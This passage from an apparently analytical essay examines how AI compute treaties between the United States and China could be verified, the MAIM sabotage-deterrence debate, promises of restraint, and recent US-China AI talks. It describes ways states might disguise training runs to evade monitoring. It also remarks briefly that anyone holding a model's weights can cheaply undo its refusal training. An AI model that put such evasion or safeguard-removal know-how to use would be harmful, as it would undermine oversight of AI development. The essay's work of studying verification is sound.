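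Whether limits can be checked also depends on which part of AI a treaty restricts. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a large training cluster is producing a customer-service model or a military planner. But a limit on the size of training runs would apply to both, so inspectors would need to measure only the size. That is closer to checking a battleship's tonnage than to working out what a satellite is for. Disclosure would still be a serious problem. *Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that inspectors might learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

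Model weights fit the dead zone much better. They are files that anyone with access can copy, and the same file can answer customers' questions or help plan an attack. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), enriching uranium for weapons in centrifuges scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, but AI has no obvious equivalent.

Limits on military uses of AI are hardly easier to check. A drone that chooses its own targets may look identical to one with a human pilot, and a software update could turn one into the other. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that past treaties relied on physical measurements. The Soviet SS-20 missile, which the 1987 treaty banned, looked like the permitted SS-25 from outside, but a neutron detector could tell them apart.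 No instrument can yet measure whether an AI system will behave dangerously. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) suggests limiting the weapons that carry AI, which works best for weapons that are easy to count. It also notes that highly specialised models may be easier to tell apart than general ones.

The theory may be too pessimistic about large clusters for another reason. Rockets became easier to distinguish partly because of where their owners put them, and governments could likewise agree to keep AI chips in registered buildings. The damage from inspection also depends on what an inspector learns. If a machine could confirm that a training run was below the limit without revealing anything else, even very widely used technology would be safe to inspect.

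### How the checks would work

Daley uses the example of the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain amount of computing. Developers would report each run before it started, but a declaration alone would not expose anyone who lied. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining verification work into confirming that declared computing did what its owner reported and confirming that there is no undeclared computing.

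Even honest declarations would miss some progress. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, then three years after signing, a training run just below the limit would achieve what had once taken about eight times the limit. Using more computing when a model runs can also add abilities without a new training run. Governments could try to limit research on better methods too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check such limits, but acknowledges that research on verification could also show people how to evade them.

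An inventory of chips would help inspectors find undeclared computing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a registered building. *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes taking apart a random sample of chips to look for tampering. If inspectors took apart one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only about a 10 per cent chance if 100 were altered.

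The inventory would miss chips that companies sold before it began and never declared. How much that matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would cap training runs at between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of these limits if each H100 did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

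| Limit on one training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10^25 operations | 1 month | 10 months |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years | 79 years |

A small hidden site is unlikely to break a limit unless the limit is low. But as AI methods improve, governments would have to lower the limit to keep covering the same dangerous abilities.

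At registered sites, inspectors could use tamper-evident logs. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry creates a mismatch with those that follow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a cluster. Inspectors could then re-run random parts of the declared work and check whether the results match. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on such re-running until mathematical proofs become practical. The logs would not cover work done at unregistered sites.

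A power meter on a building's supply cable could detect AI training without relying on the operator's own equipment. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power demand rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method of spotting this rhythm on simulated data centres. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but the method still detected at least 87 per cent of disguised runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also roughly doubled or tripled the computing needed for the same result, and sometimes increased it further.

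These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre, and other machines with a regular cycle could trigger the alarm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place, though re-running the declared work tightens that limit.

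The most ambitious proposal is hardware that can prove a claim without revealing the work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes one version:

1. While a training run is under way, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are codes that identify the data without revealing them, and the owner cannot later pass off different data as the originals.
2. The owner later brings the data to a secure data centre that both countries oversee.
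3. A computer there checks the data against the codes, then runs a test, for example of whether the run stayed below the limit.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

The test can also stay secret, which matters if it contains dangerous knowledge about biological weapons or if a developer could train a model to pass it. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated a simpler system in which organisations ran agreed code on each other's private data. Harack thinks today's protected chips are good enough for commercial secrets, but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

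Each country might also suspect the other of building a flaw into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving every device two security processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. That would make sabotage much harder, but the system would still miss chips that never had the processors.

Governments could look for hidden sites soonest through whistleblowers, interviews and spies, which need no new technology. These methods may fail if only a few loyal people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent kinds of check, three technical and three based on people. If each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, all six together would have an 88 per cent chance. But most of the technical checks would fail together if a site stayed hidden. Baker and colleagues also expected states to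 be able to get round the technical checks until researchers had made substantial progress.

An agreement may become harder to check as it ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development during which computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to build AI more advanced than what existed when the pause began. The pause holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In a version where both countries also do verified safety research, it lasts until about month 25, or about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

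Chips do more work per watt each year, which has a similar effect. Suppose a hidden site that must stay below 10 megawatts would need 60 months to match the best model. If the cheater waited three years and could then obtain new chips, the site would need only about 15 months.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted seven. Inspections were meant to help because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than scientific findings.

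He argues that AI could turn this problem into a loop. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. Its rival is then less sure that the country is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks reveal more, so the fear of spying grows. Better AI can make this worse because the same analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also use harmless-looking records to reveal a laboratory's schedule or the weak points of a country's computing. The inspected country must also worry about what future systems will extract from data it hands over today.

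The earlier model of inspection shows how this could happen. In that model, an agreement was possible only if inspectors had at least a one-in-nine chance (about 11 per cent) of catching a cheater in each period, and if inspection added no more than 0.05 to the inspecting state's chance of winning a war. Suppose current monitoring has an 8 per cent chance of catching a cheater and adds 0.04 to the chance of winning. An agreement is impossible because the monitoring is too weak. If better analysis raises the figures to 12 per cent and 0.06, an agreement is still impossible, because inspection now gives away too much. If engineers could then cut the 0.06 to 0.04 while keeping the 12 per cent chance of detection, the monitoring would meet both conditions.

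Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to reduce the leak in this way. Before an agreement starts, a technical body would list what each instrument can reveal beyond compliance and test what an analyst could learn by combining the instrument's results with other data. The inspected country could audit what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley says it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

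His other remedies address the politics. Independent teams would test alleged ways of cheating under conditions agreed beforehand and publish how uncertain the results are, so that opponents could not treat every imaginable trick as proof that checking is hopeless. The United States and China would start joint tests before their negotiating positions hardened. Scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, and AI would need much shorter cycles. Checks would also have to run during training and lead quickly to agreed penalties, because once a model has been trained and copied, it is too late to prevent the violation.

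Daley identifies a real danger, but he has not shown that the loop is inevitable. In the 1970s, satellites made missile limits far easier to check, and more agreements became possible. But satellites photographed silos without exposing what was inside, while checking a training run may require records of the work itself. New monitoring helps if it makes cheating easier to detect without exposing much more information.

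### What a limit would cost civilians

Limiting battleships in 1922 saved governments money and didn't restrict commerce, because merchants had no use for battleships. A limit on AI would also restrict products that companies want to sell and that governments hope will speed up medicine, science and economic growth. A limit on military AI alone would avoid this, but it would again raise the problem of distinguishing military from civilian AI. German delegates at the Hague in 1899 had a similar worry about Russia's railways.

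Dual use makes cheating harder to detect, and it also makes cheating more tempting because restraint means giving up civilian gains. If each state in the repeated game loses 1 per period this way, mutual restraint is worth 2 instead of 3. With the same weight on the future as before, restraint then survives a delay of two periods in responding to cheating, down from six. Inspectors need a one-in-three chance of catching a cheater in each period, up from one in nine. If the civilian loss reached 2, mutual restraint would be worth no more than a race, so even perfect inspection could not make it attractive.

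Companies would have more say over limits on AI than shipyards had over naval limits in 1922. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that lawmakers in the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter rules because they feared falling behind.

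The burden on companies depends on the rule. Requiring safety tests before release would mostly cause delay. A ban on training runs above 10^27 operations would let companies keep selling smaller models, while a ban above 10^24 would stop them from training new models even at sizes they have sold for years. Civilian demand can also help with verification. Chip makers developed confidential computing, which protects data during processing, because businesses wanted it. Harack expects customers to pay for proof that an AI service follows its own rules. Some of the hardware needed to verify a treaty might therefore exist before governments agree on one.

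The agreement in Daley's example would place little burden on civilians, because countries would have to declare large training runs but could continue them. Each side would give up some secrecy in return for warning of what the other is doing. He accepts that a country would have little reason to join if it expected its lead to become permanent.

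## Could threats of sabotage or promises of restraint replace parity?

A country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept limits, and its rivals have a strong reason to stop it while they still can. One proposal is for states to threaten to disable each other's most dangerous projects. Another is for the leader to show convincingly that it would not use its advantage to overrun anyone.

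### How the threat would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence through threats of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance through superintelligence sabotages the project. Neither state makes such a bid because each expects the other to respond this way.

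For a threat of sabotage to work, the threatening state has to detect its rival's AI project in time and be able to disrupt it. The rival must believe that the state would do so, and both sides need a similar idea of which projects would trigger sabotage. An attack on a data centre must also not escalate into a general war.

The clearest red line Hendrycks has proposed is using a large fleet of AI systems to do AI research without people. Responses to crossing it would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest response gives the rival chances to back down.

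Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to make the arrangement more stable. States would discuss their red lines and likely responses in advance. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians. They would learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services, and AI systems might eventually carry out inspections. States would avoid protecting their projects so well that rivals could no longer disable them.

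Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, criticize the proposal for not clearly distinguishing a forecast from a recommendation. The difference matters because states might well sabotage each other's projects without deterring anyone.

### A threat against building

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens sabotage in response to a rival's AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, where they describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM amounts to a standing threat of preventive attack by a state that cannot trust its rival's promises about the future.

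The formula for a nuclear standoff in Tan's paper helps to show why the timing matters. A first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with an 80 per cent chance of disarming the victim pays for any prize above 262.5. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 9,100. Tan sees no equivalent protection in a race to AGI, because a winner that controlled its system would dominate the loser before the loser could retaliate. MAIM tries to supply that protection by having the loser act earlier.

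The comparison with Iran is not very encouraging. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The United States later bombed Iran's nuclear programme, in 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

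### Seeing the project in time

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks MAIM's critical weakness is that rivals' progress is hard to observe. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less computing than leading American models, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress may also come in bursts, at many laboratories at once. Spying on those laboratories could raise tensions, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its technology too.

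A state could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. Suppose its intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. If one case in 20 is real, about two thirds of the alarms will be false.

Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Schelling's reassuring result about such spirals assumed that both sides know the original risks, which AI rivals might not.

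Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that governments would be tempted to sabotage a rival's project even if nobody had named the practice, but this does not show that announcing the threat makes mistakes less likely. To reduce mistakes, they rely on the added measures, particularly talks and inspections, which rivals would have to agree on first.

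They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis worries that it could take only days or weeks. The longer estimate seems more likely if each round of improvement requires training a new model.

### Where is the line?

MIRI objects that a state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, and Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection. The recent record supports them. OpenAI's agents completed a growing share of their research tasks during 2026, and no particular day marked a change from helping researchers to replacing them.

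Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work even when the line that triggers retaliation is vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence because such an attack is difficult anyway, and the threat did not keep the Volt Typhoon hackers out of American infrastructure. A vague threat may deter the final act but not the preparations for it, and in the case of AI, MAIM has to stop the preparations.

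Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could see these more easily, but countries would have to delay some of the civilian benefits of AI.

He also finds the original plan circular. States would threaten sabotage to demand inspections, but they might need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by saying that states can begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. The espionage would have to be good enough to make the first threats believable.

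### Is the prize too large?

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers can return to a saved copy of a model if someone corrupts its training, and an attack on hardware is unlikely to reach every site. Abecassis reports that in war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other and both kept going. If each side loses three months to sabotage twice a year, work that should take two years takes four, but neither side gains on the other.

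Hendrycks and Khoja expect longer delays. They think powerful states could block supplies of the best hardware for months or years, and the biggest data centres are hard to put underground.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a more basic problem. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its AI programme bears "essentially the same costs" as one whose programme a rival destroys. If so, the state may as well continue its programme despite the threat of sabotage.

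Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat should apply to especially dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, so that a state that avoids them can keep its other AI. The table shows how much this helps if successful sabotage also destroys the other AI of a state that uses those methods, and failed sabotage leaves that state with the prize.

| Value of the AI a state keeps if it holds back | Value of the prize | Extra punishment after successful sabotage | How often sabotage must succeed to deter |
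|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | Always |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 94% |

The first row shows RAND's objection and the second shows the reply. The reply works in principle, but sabotage must still be very reliable, and its reliability must rise as the prize grows. Abecassis likewise argues that merely delaying a rival's bid for world domination seems too weak a threat. He thinks states would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would make escalation more likely. In the example, a prize of 1,000 would require a punishment of 650 to bring the necessary success rate down to 60 per cent.

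Leaders may be more cautious than assumed in the table, because many people would refuse a small chance of an enormous prize if the likely result was a ruined investment and a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop every determined racer. A state that expects sabotage has to spend on protection, which leaves less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable case that MAIM would have some benefit, but it describes a slower and more suspicious race and does not show that both sides would hold back.

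### Would anyone carry it out?

The threat of retaliation can deter a state from attacking a rival's AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear review allowed nuclear retaliation against a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they doubted their sabotage would work. Most governments today also regard training AI as legitimate and bombing data centres as an act of war.

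Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once governments understand the stakes, as attitudes to nuclear deterrence did. RAND complains that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act. A change in norms might make sabotage easier to justify in public, but it would not remove the danger of nuclear retaliation.

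They also say that MAIM does not require attackers to be identifiable, since fear of sabotage can deter a rival no matter who carries it out. Yet they want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A company that blames a failed training run on a software bug will not receive the warning. If it realises the run was sabotaged, the saboteur loses the protection of secrecy.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence by threat of sabotage to racing, because it would slow both sides. But they warn that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. This could happen even if neither government wanted to defeat MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and the security needed for that would make sabotage harder.

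### Can the leader promise not to use its advantage?

A threat to sabotage a project if it continues implies a promise to leave it alone if it stops. The leading country may also have reason to promise restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, which they call "trampling", even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. This reassurance is meant to protect the United States from a preventive war.

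Two problems make such a promise hard to believe. A penalty that looks large today might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because leaders leave office and power may alter the ones who stay. Patell and Guest sort the possible penalties and payments into four kinds:

| Kind of cost | Example | When the state pays |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Money spent on mobilising troops | Now, whatever it does later |
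| Instalment | Upkeep of a foreign base | Later, whatever it does |
| Tied hands | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Later, only if it breaks the promise |
| Reducible | A deposit that it can recover | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise |

A leader cannot show that it is peaceful by accepting sunk costs, whether all at once or in instalments. Suppose the leader would lose 20 in a preventive war, and an aggressive leader expects to gain 100 by dominating its rival later. A peaceful leader would give up 15 to avoid the war, but so would an aggressive one, so the rival could not tell them apart. If avoiding the war meant giving up 25, the peaceful leader would rather risk the war, while the aggressive one would still make the sacrifice.

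Tied hands and deposits can work because breaking the promise triggers a loss. In the example, that loss has to be at least 100 to restrain the aggressive leader. Damage to a country's reputation would probably be much smaller. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might no longer need other countries' goodwill.

### Measures the United States could start now

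Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Regular diplomacy could renew American assurances as leaders change. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. But models don't always follow these documents, and someone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests. Hardware that blocks dangerous abilities may need several more years of development. Even a model with no obvious military abilities could contribute to research that leads to new weapons.

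The American government could also give Congress more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and adopt a policy against striking first. Congress could strengthen its control over the use of force, but a law worded like one earlier bill might not cover an AI-enabled first strike. That bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. Some of these measures could backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might convince rivals that such weapons are close.

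### Stronger and more speculative guarantees

The paper's three most ambitious ideas would place physical limits on the United States:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack two places at once.
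- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up much of the American arsenal, and neither side could be able to trick them about whether an attack had occurred. A weapon that switches itself off inside a certain country's airspace would be simpler, because it only needs to know where it is.
- **Automatic degradation.** An American first strike would trigger the locking or destruction of important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. The closest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could be disastrous.

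Rivals would also need to know that the United States was not building a second set of weapons or AI systems without these limits. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today, and they do not claim that it should.

### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it difficult to make a believable promise of restraint if rivals were certain it would gain a decisive advantage. They are more hopeful about the more likely case, in which rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible and whether the United States will get it or would use it.

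Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader trampled it and 20 in a preventive war that was sure to stop the leader. If the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, it will attack unless it thinks the chance of being trampled is below 20 per cent. If it gives the leader only a 50 per cent chance of gaining that advantage, it can accept up to a 40 per cent chance that the leader would then trample it. Fairly weak assurances might therefore be enough to prevent an attack, and they would only have to hold until the rival caught up.

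The weaker measures therefore manage the commitment problem while the danger is in doubt, but they could fail once compounding progress made a decisive advantage look certain. The stronger measures come closer to solving the problem because they take away part of the leader's advantage. If another country can destroy the chips on which American power depends, the United States is no longer free to trample other countries. This resembles the old European practice of compensating rivals for one state's gains, and it restores some of the balance that the promise was supposed to replace. Patell and Guest acknowledge that, for hardware limits at least, the difference between restraint and a balance of power is partly a matter of definition.

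Researchers at RAND have proposed making an AI advantage less useful. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, but without slowing American AI. The emphasis on resilience borrows from second-strike forces, because a state that can survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens. A state can start building resilience without trusting anyone, though it cannot know what it will have to survive.

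### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because concepts such as deterrence and mutual vulnerability help to describe the rivalry precisely, including what is new about it. She cites a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear security dilemma with a race to innovate. In it, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

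The contest between hiding weapons and finding them also continues with AI. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* expects AI to help with both. Better sensors might find missile submarines, but underwater drones could imitate the submarines and mislead searchers. Any advantage might therefore be brief and hard to measure, which could discourage a first strike but encourage rivals to keep arming.

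The nuclear comparison is much weaker for detection. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that their monopoly had ended. AI researchers have no comparable way to detect superintelligence, and experts may disagree for some time about whether it has arrived. The bombing of Hiroshima also made the power of the atomic bomb clear to everyone, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. And a nuclear weapon has no goals of its own, so nuclear security mostly means controlling people.

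Private companies lead AI development, which also complicates threats and promises. A government cannot easily promise restraint on behalf of a company, and rivals may not see much difference between the company and the government. According to a study that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated the work of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

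In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a comparable agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would look like.

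## Has near-equality restrained the United States and China so far?

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI without agreeing on what a stable rivalry would look like. Since November 2024, their leaders have endorsed human control of nuclear decisions, started a dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither country has promised to build less. Whether parity explains any of this depends partly on how equal the two countries are, which varies by measure.

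### How close are they?

The gap between the two countries is smallest in published models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, and American companies have kept some of their strongest models from general release, so the real gap may be wider. If progress has sped up, as METR found at Anthropic, each month of the gap also represents a larger difference in capability.

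The difference in chips is much larger. Epoch AI attributes only about one in twenty of the world's advanced AI chips to China. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 20 November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best. He said China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent was defending American export policy, so this is not an independent estimate. Counting chips by owner misses the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

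China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2024, and it has been adding generating capacity much faster. That advantage will matter more if China gets enough chips to use the power.

Military use is the hardest to compare. An American official said in 2024 that US forces had used AI to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is far less evidence of how its systems would perform. American combat experience is probably an advantage, but strikes on militias are weak evidence of how US systems would perform in a war with China.

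| Measure | Who leads | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published models | United States | About seven months on average, 2023–2025 |
| Advanced chips | United States | About one chip in twenty is known to be in China |
| Electricity | China | More than twice American generation |
| Military use | Probably the United States | No comparable measurement |

The outcome of a cyber crisis next month would depend mainly on the models and tools each side already has, and the two sides may be fairly close in these. Over a ten-year competition, chips and electricity would matter more, and the United States leads in chips and China in electricity.

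### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The wording covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still misread a radar signal or recommend a launch to a leader who has ten minutes to decide.

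Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

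On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

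The White House also said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Chinese officials have kept the old name. On 28 September a foreign ministry spokesman spoke of an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). The name could matter because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an official could argue that an accident with an ordinary AI model did not count as an "SI incident".

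Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told NBC News that they both thought guardrails were good, at least at a minimal level. Asked what that level was, he said they had not got into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he rejected global regulation of AI the same day.

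The next day, Bessent described a further agreement in two different ways. He first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, which would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target. Later in the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had approved the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

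The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general:

| Subject | American officials | Chinese accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Dialogue on AI |
| Guardrails in Shenzhen | Both leaders favoured at least minimal ones | No mention of guardrails, but Xi called for coordination against security risks |
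| Military use | Both leaders agreed that people must be involved | No specific agreement, but Xi said AI must always remain under human control |
| Global rules | Trump opposed them | The United Nations should be the main channel |

These accounts do not directly contradict each other. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since it fits China's general position. But only the American side has published the promise, which makes it easier for China to reinterpret later.

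It is also unclear whether the dialogue met by its November deadline. On 17 November the talks were still to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the two presidents discussed AI there. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate session between officials. The presidents' conversation might count as the promised exchange, but if the exchange was supposed to be a working meeting on testing methods and incident reports, those accounts don't show that it took place.

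### Why this is not arms control

Erica Lonergan, whose research on cyber operations found little evidence of escalation, argues that the September agreements should not be judged as arms control. They would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power. They also include no enforcement or verification, although researchers have proposed methods for checking computing use. Either government could double its largest training run without breaking any of the agreements.

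Lonergan instead calls the dialogue and the incident channel confidence-building measures, because they are meant to make each side more transparent to the other. The 2024 statement and the agreement Bessent described come closer to restraint in use, but neither includes a way to check compliance.

The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, American officials had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The hotline was a teleprinter link, which gave both sides a written text and time to translate it. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying only to help a damaged American ship. The hotline did not limit weapons, and both countries' arsenals kept growing.

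The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further by setting rules for behaviour. American and Soviet warships and aircraft had been harassing each other, and some had collided. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met regularly to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop, and the agreement did not limit the size of either navy.

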